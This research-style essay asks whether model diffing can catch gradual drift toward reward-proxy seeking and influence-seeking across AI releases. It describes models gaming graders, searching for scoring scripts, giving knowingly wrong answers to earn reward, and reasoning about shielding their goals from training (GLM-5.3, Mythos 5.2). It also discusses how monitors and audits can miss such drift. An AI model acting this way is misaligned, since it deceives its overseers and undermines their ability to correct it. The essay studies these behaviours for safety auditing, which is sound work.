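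How often the disposition shows up also matters, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Anthropic's NLA descriptions for Opus 4.8 referred to an unmentioned grader in about 5% of training episodes. If a model planned to gain influence in one conversation out of 10,000, a feature for those plans would be active in 500 times fewer conversations and would reduce the average error proportionally less. A crosscoder is therefore much more likely to learn a feature for proxy-seeking.

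Traits don't always change smoothly, which could make drift easier to detect. In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, the features that shifted had levelled off by about the third to fifth update, while accuracy continued to improve. If other training runs behave like this, slow drift across a model family would consist of a quick shift in each run, and an auditor with closely spaced checkpoints might see those shifts. However, the experiment covered only 20 updates on one kind of problem, so it is weak evidence about other runs.

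### Picking out the right features

Even when the crosscoder learns a feature for a change, the person or model reading the labels still has to recognize that it matters. Suppose a diff yields 6,000 exclusive features, of which 10 matter, and a reader flags 80% of those 10 and 2% of the rest. That gives 8 correct flags and about 120 false ones, so only about one flag in 16 is correct.

| Share of the other features wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Flags that are real |
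|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 30 | 21% |
| 2% | 8 | 120 | 6% |
| 6.5% | 8 | 389 | 2% |

The last row uses the rate from a real diff of Llama and Qwen, in which Claude flagged 602 of 9,262 active and interpretable features (6.5%), mostly for general kinds of harm.

Even an accurate reader can flag too many features to test. If testing a flagged feature by steering takes half an hour, the 128 flags in the middle row take 64 hours, and the next release brings a new list. If the reader's errors were independent, requiring a flag to recur over two releases would leave only about 2 false alarms (0.02² × 5,990), along with 6 of the 10 real features. But a reader who misjudges a label once will probably misjudge it again, so the real gain would be smaller.

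The illustration is also optimistic in assuming that the 10 features are on the list. If drift strengthens features that both versions share, none of the 10 will be exclusive to one version.

A correctly labelled feature can still mislead readers about a model's behaviour. OpenAI describes a model that may correctly recognise an alignment evaluation but conclude that the rewarded behaviour is to follow every instruction, when the test is meant to check that it refuses dangerous ones. Someone who saw an "alignment evaluation" feature grow would probably expect better behaviour, but in this case they would be wrong. Influence-seeking is even harder to identify, because features for file permissions, credentials or long-term planning would look like ordinary signs of a more capable agent, and usually would be.

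### A sound reference version

A diff shows change, so a disposition that the reference version already has won't appear in it. This matters because developers use their earlier models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with prior Anthropic models suggests that unknown severe misalignment affecting a model across contexts is unlikely. Anthropic also has other arguments for this, including its alignment tests. But slow drift would weaken the argument from precedent more than a sudden change would, because each model would look much like a predecessor that had seemed safe.

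There may no longer be a clean reference for proxy-seeking among recent releases. Anthropic has used internal readouts to measure how often its models treat an audit as a test and behave differently as a result. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the share of transcripts that scored 6 or higher: 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An auditor who diffed Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5 might notice the 11-point rise, but not the 32% already present in Opus 5.

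These scores are useful because they put several releases on one internal scale, which a list of features from separate diffs can't do. They don't directly measure proxy-seeking, since a model can recognise a test without trying to score well on it. Cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how test awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

A base model would be a cleaner reference, but a diff against it includes every change post-training made. Influence-seeking is presumably rarer than drift towards proxies, so an older release is more likely to be free of it. But an auditor would have to confirm this with the same tests that might miss influence-seeking in the new release.

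### Whether drift would need new features

The best argument for diffing is that it doesn't require a list of known faults. The copyright feature in GPT-OSS surprised the people who found it, whereas anyone writing a test for proxy-seeking has to anticipate the form it will take. Some broad changes of character have also depended on a few steerable directions, such as the persona directions in GPT-4o and Qwen. If a growing habit of gaming graders worked the same way, an auditor would need to notice only a handful of features.

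A sceptic can answer that researchers deliberately trained those models to misbehave, and that such narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning mainly adjusts existing capabilities and rarely creates new ones. Drift would then consist of small increases in many shared features. The low match between traits and single features in Llama also suggests this.

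That objection is strong against searching only for exclusive features, but weaker against diffing in general. Combining ten shared features transferred Llama's sycophancy to Qwen, even though none of them was labeled as sycophancy. However, it is hard to know which ten to combine. An auditor with a trait in mind can measure its direction in every version, but this gives up the main advantage of diffing, which is that auditors don't have to choose a trait in advance.

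Soubki and colleagues' experiment suggests a compromise. They ranked features by their correlation with reward before training began, and the ranking generally predicted which way the features would move. A developer could use such a ranking as a watch list based on the reward rather than on guesses about what might go wrong. The list would be imperfect because the correlations can change during training and some of the control features also moved for a while. Soubki and colleagues also say that their equation accounts for changes but can't forecast a whole run.

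They also suggest subtracting a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward. If the penalty is based on a feature's activation, this is the step Anthropic deliberately avoids in its feature monitoring.

#### Better planning with unchanged goals

Behaviour could also drift while the model's goals stay the same. For example, a coding model might give the same weight to passing tests in every version. The first version can affect its score only through the quality of its code, but the fifth plans well enough to search the file system for the scoring script, and does so. A diff would show stronger features for planning and tool use, which the developer wanted.

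The disposition has changed by the definition used here, because the model now acts differently in the same kind of situation. But the diff can't find a changed feature for the goal, because there isn't one. Influence-seeking is especially prone to changing this way, since more access and resources help with nearly any goal once a model can plan how to use them.

The actions themselves may still be detectable. A "strategic manipulation" feature became active when Mythos Preview searched for its scoring criteria, whatever its goals were. Monitoring features on agent transcripts or reading the transcripts can catch an event like that, but a model diff run on web pages almost certainly can't. For this kind of drift, it makes more sense to give each version the same opportunities to cheat or gain access and compare what they do.

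### Signs that researchers found without a diff

Several recent findings look like early forms of these dispositions, and researchers found most of them by reading what models wrote.

Soubki and colleagues cite work on production reinforcement learning by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) as showing that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment. If so, a model that learns to exploit its graders may also start to misbehave in ways unrelated to the graded tasks. Trait hitchhiking can lead to a similar result without a flaw in the reward.

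In a related case, by the end of one reinforcement learning run focused on capabilities, an OpenAI model sometimes reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately that OpenAI found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was in an alignment evaluation, or in training at all. OpenAI calls this kind of reasoning metagaming.

#### GLM-5.3

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its answers, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account in deciding what to do. They call this update-aware reasoning, and found it while reviewing standard tests for Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. Nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models, and the researchers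 had not tried to bring the behaviour out.

GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes it calling resistance to shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals for later.

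Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, but they don't have the training history to confirm it. If they are right, the model's reasoning about what would earn reward later extended to how its answers would shape its successors, which would be a path from proxy-seeking to a mild form of influence-seeking. Checkpoints from that run would be an excellent test for a diff. Højmark and Newman want researchers to study the behaviour throughout training, not just in the final model.

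#### Claude Mythos 5.2

In one training episode, Claude Mythos 5.2 combined the two dispositions in a single answer. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are one underlying model with different safeguards. According to N8 Programs, the model knew that the published answer to a problem was wrong, but suspected that the answer key would still reward it and reasoned that an honest answer would score worse. Anthropic's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, adds that the model considered whether giving the expected answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. It appeared to dismiss this thought but still gave the expected answer.

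Anthropic did not judge the episode misaligned and saw no wider pattern of self-preservation, but it built a test for whether models protect their goals from training. The episode is weak evidence of a disposition, but better evidence that outputs can be ambiguous, because a model that optimized only for reward would have given the same answer. Only the written reasoning makes it possible to tell the two motives apart, and even that doesn't settle which one determined the answer.

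Diffing can also miss a goal that a model protects from training. If the model succeeds, the goal stays the same, so comparing the old and new versions won't reveal the goal an auditor would want to examine. A diff might find the reasoning that protects the goal, if that reasoning is new, but it would not find the goal itself.

These cases are some evidence against needing diffs today, since reading transcripts was enough to find them. That would change if models stopped writing such reasoning down, or if it became too rare for anyone to notice.

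### Harm with no change inside any model

Even a perfect diff would miss one kind of slow failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that incremental AI development alone could lead people to lose influence over the systems that run their societies. Existing trends and incentives would cause this loss, even if no AI system were openly hostile.

Suppose a government office uses a model to draft 10% of its decisions one year and 90% five years later, and the staff gradually stop checking the drafts. The model could be the same copy throughout, with identical activations on every text, so a diff would correctly show no change. But people would rely on the model much more, and an auditor would have to measure that in the office, for example by counting how often the staff overrule a draft.

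*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of this kind, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress in AI. That assumption affects how likely the outcome is, but diffing would miss any harm that comes from wider use of an unchanged model either way. Drift inside models could also add to the loss of influence, and a diff could detect only that part.

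### What a direct test would look like

Soubki and colleagues came close to testing slow drift in a second experiment, on sycophancy. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each question included a hint about what somebody else had suggested. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, and after 100 updates they tested whether changing a wrong hint changed the model's answer.

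| Hints right in training | Effect of a wrong hint after training |
|---|---|
| No hints | Near zero |
| 10% | Near zero |
| 25% | Near zero |
| 50%, 75% or 90% | The model follows almost every wrong hint |

With four options, a random hint is right 25% of the time, so the model learned to follow hints only when they carried information. This is a small example of proxy-seeking, because the hint was a useful stand-in for the right answer during training and the model kept following it when it was wrong, even though the reward was not flawed.

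However, the experiment did not test detection. Soubki and colleagues knew which tendency to measure, they didn't diff the models, and the final effect was far too large to count as slow drift. In another experiment, they left the SAE features unlabeled because their question didn't require labels.

Their set-up could still serve as the basis for a direct test, since the accuracy of the hints works as a dial for how strongly training favours the tendency. It would go roughly as follows:

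1. **Two series.** Train two series of ten versions from one open model, with the same ordinary updates to knowledge, style and coding skill. Mix hint tasks into every update. In the control series the hints are no better than chance, and in the drifting series they are slightly better.
2. **Small steps.** Adjust the dial until the tendency rises by about one percentage point per version. Confirming a single step from 20% to 21% takes about 26,000 answers from each version.
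3. **Influence.** Build a second pair of series in which an agent scores slightly better if it keeps access that it no longer needs.
4. **Blind auditors.** Give auditors both series without telling them which is which or what to look for. Some of them get diffs between neighbouring versions and against the original, while others get only the models' answers or logits.
5. **Timing.** Record the version at which each group picks out the drifting series, and whether its description matches the planted tendency.

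One pair of series would prove little, since an auditor who guesses would be right half the time. With ten pairs, guessing would get nine or more right only about 1% of the time. Ten pairs with ten versions in each series would require 200 models, which is feasible at half a billion parameters but not at the size of a frontier model.

The ordinary updates are essential, because a model trained on hints alone would probably have the kind of obvious trace that makes narrow fine-tunes easy to diagnose. The auditors should see activations on each version's own answers as well as on fixed text. Unlike Soubki and colleagues, the experimenters would let every layer change, so that the disposition could appear wherever training put it.

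Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. Experimenters could use such measurements from real training runs to choose the strength of the push, so that the drift they plant is of a realistic size.

The comparison between groups would matter more than any single score. If auditors with diffs identified the drifting series at the fourth version, and auditors with only the answers identified it at the ninth, the diffs would give a developer five extra releases in which to act. That would justify a good deal of computing. If both groups identified it at the same version, the developer would do better to spend the money on collecting more answers.
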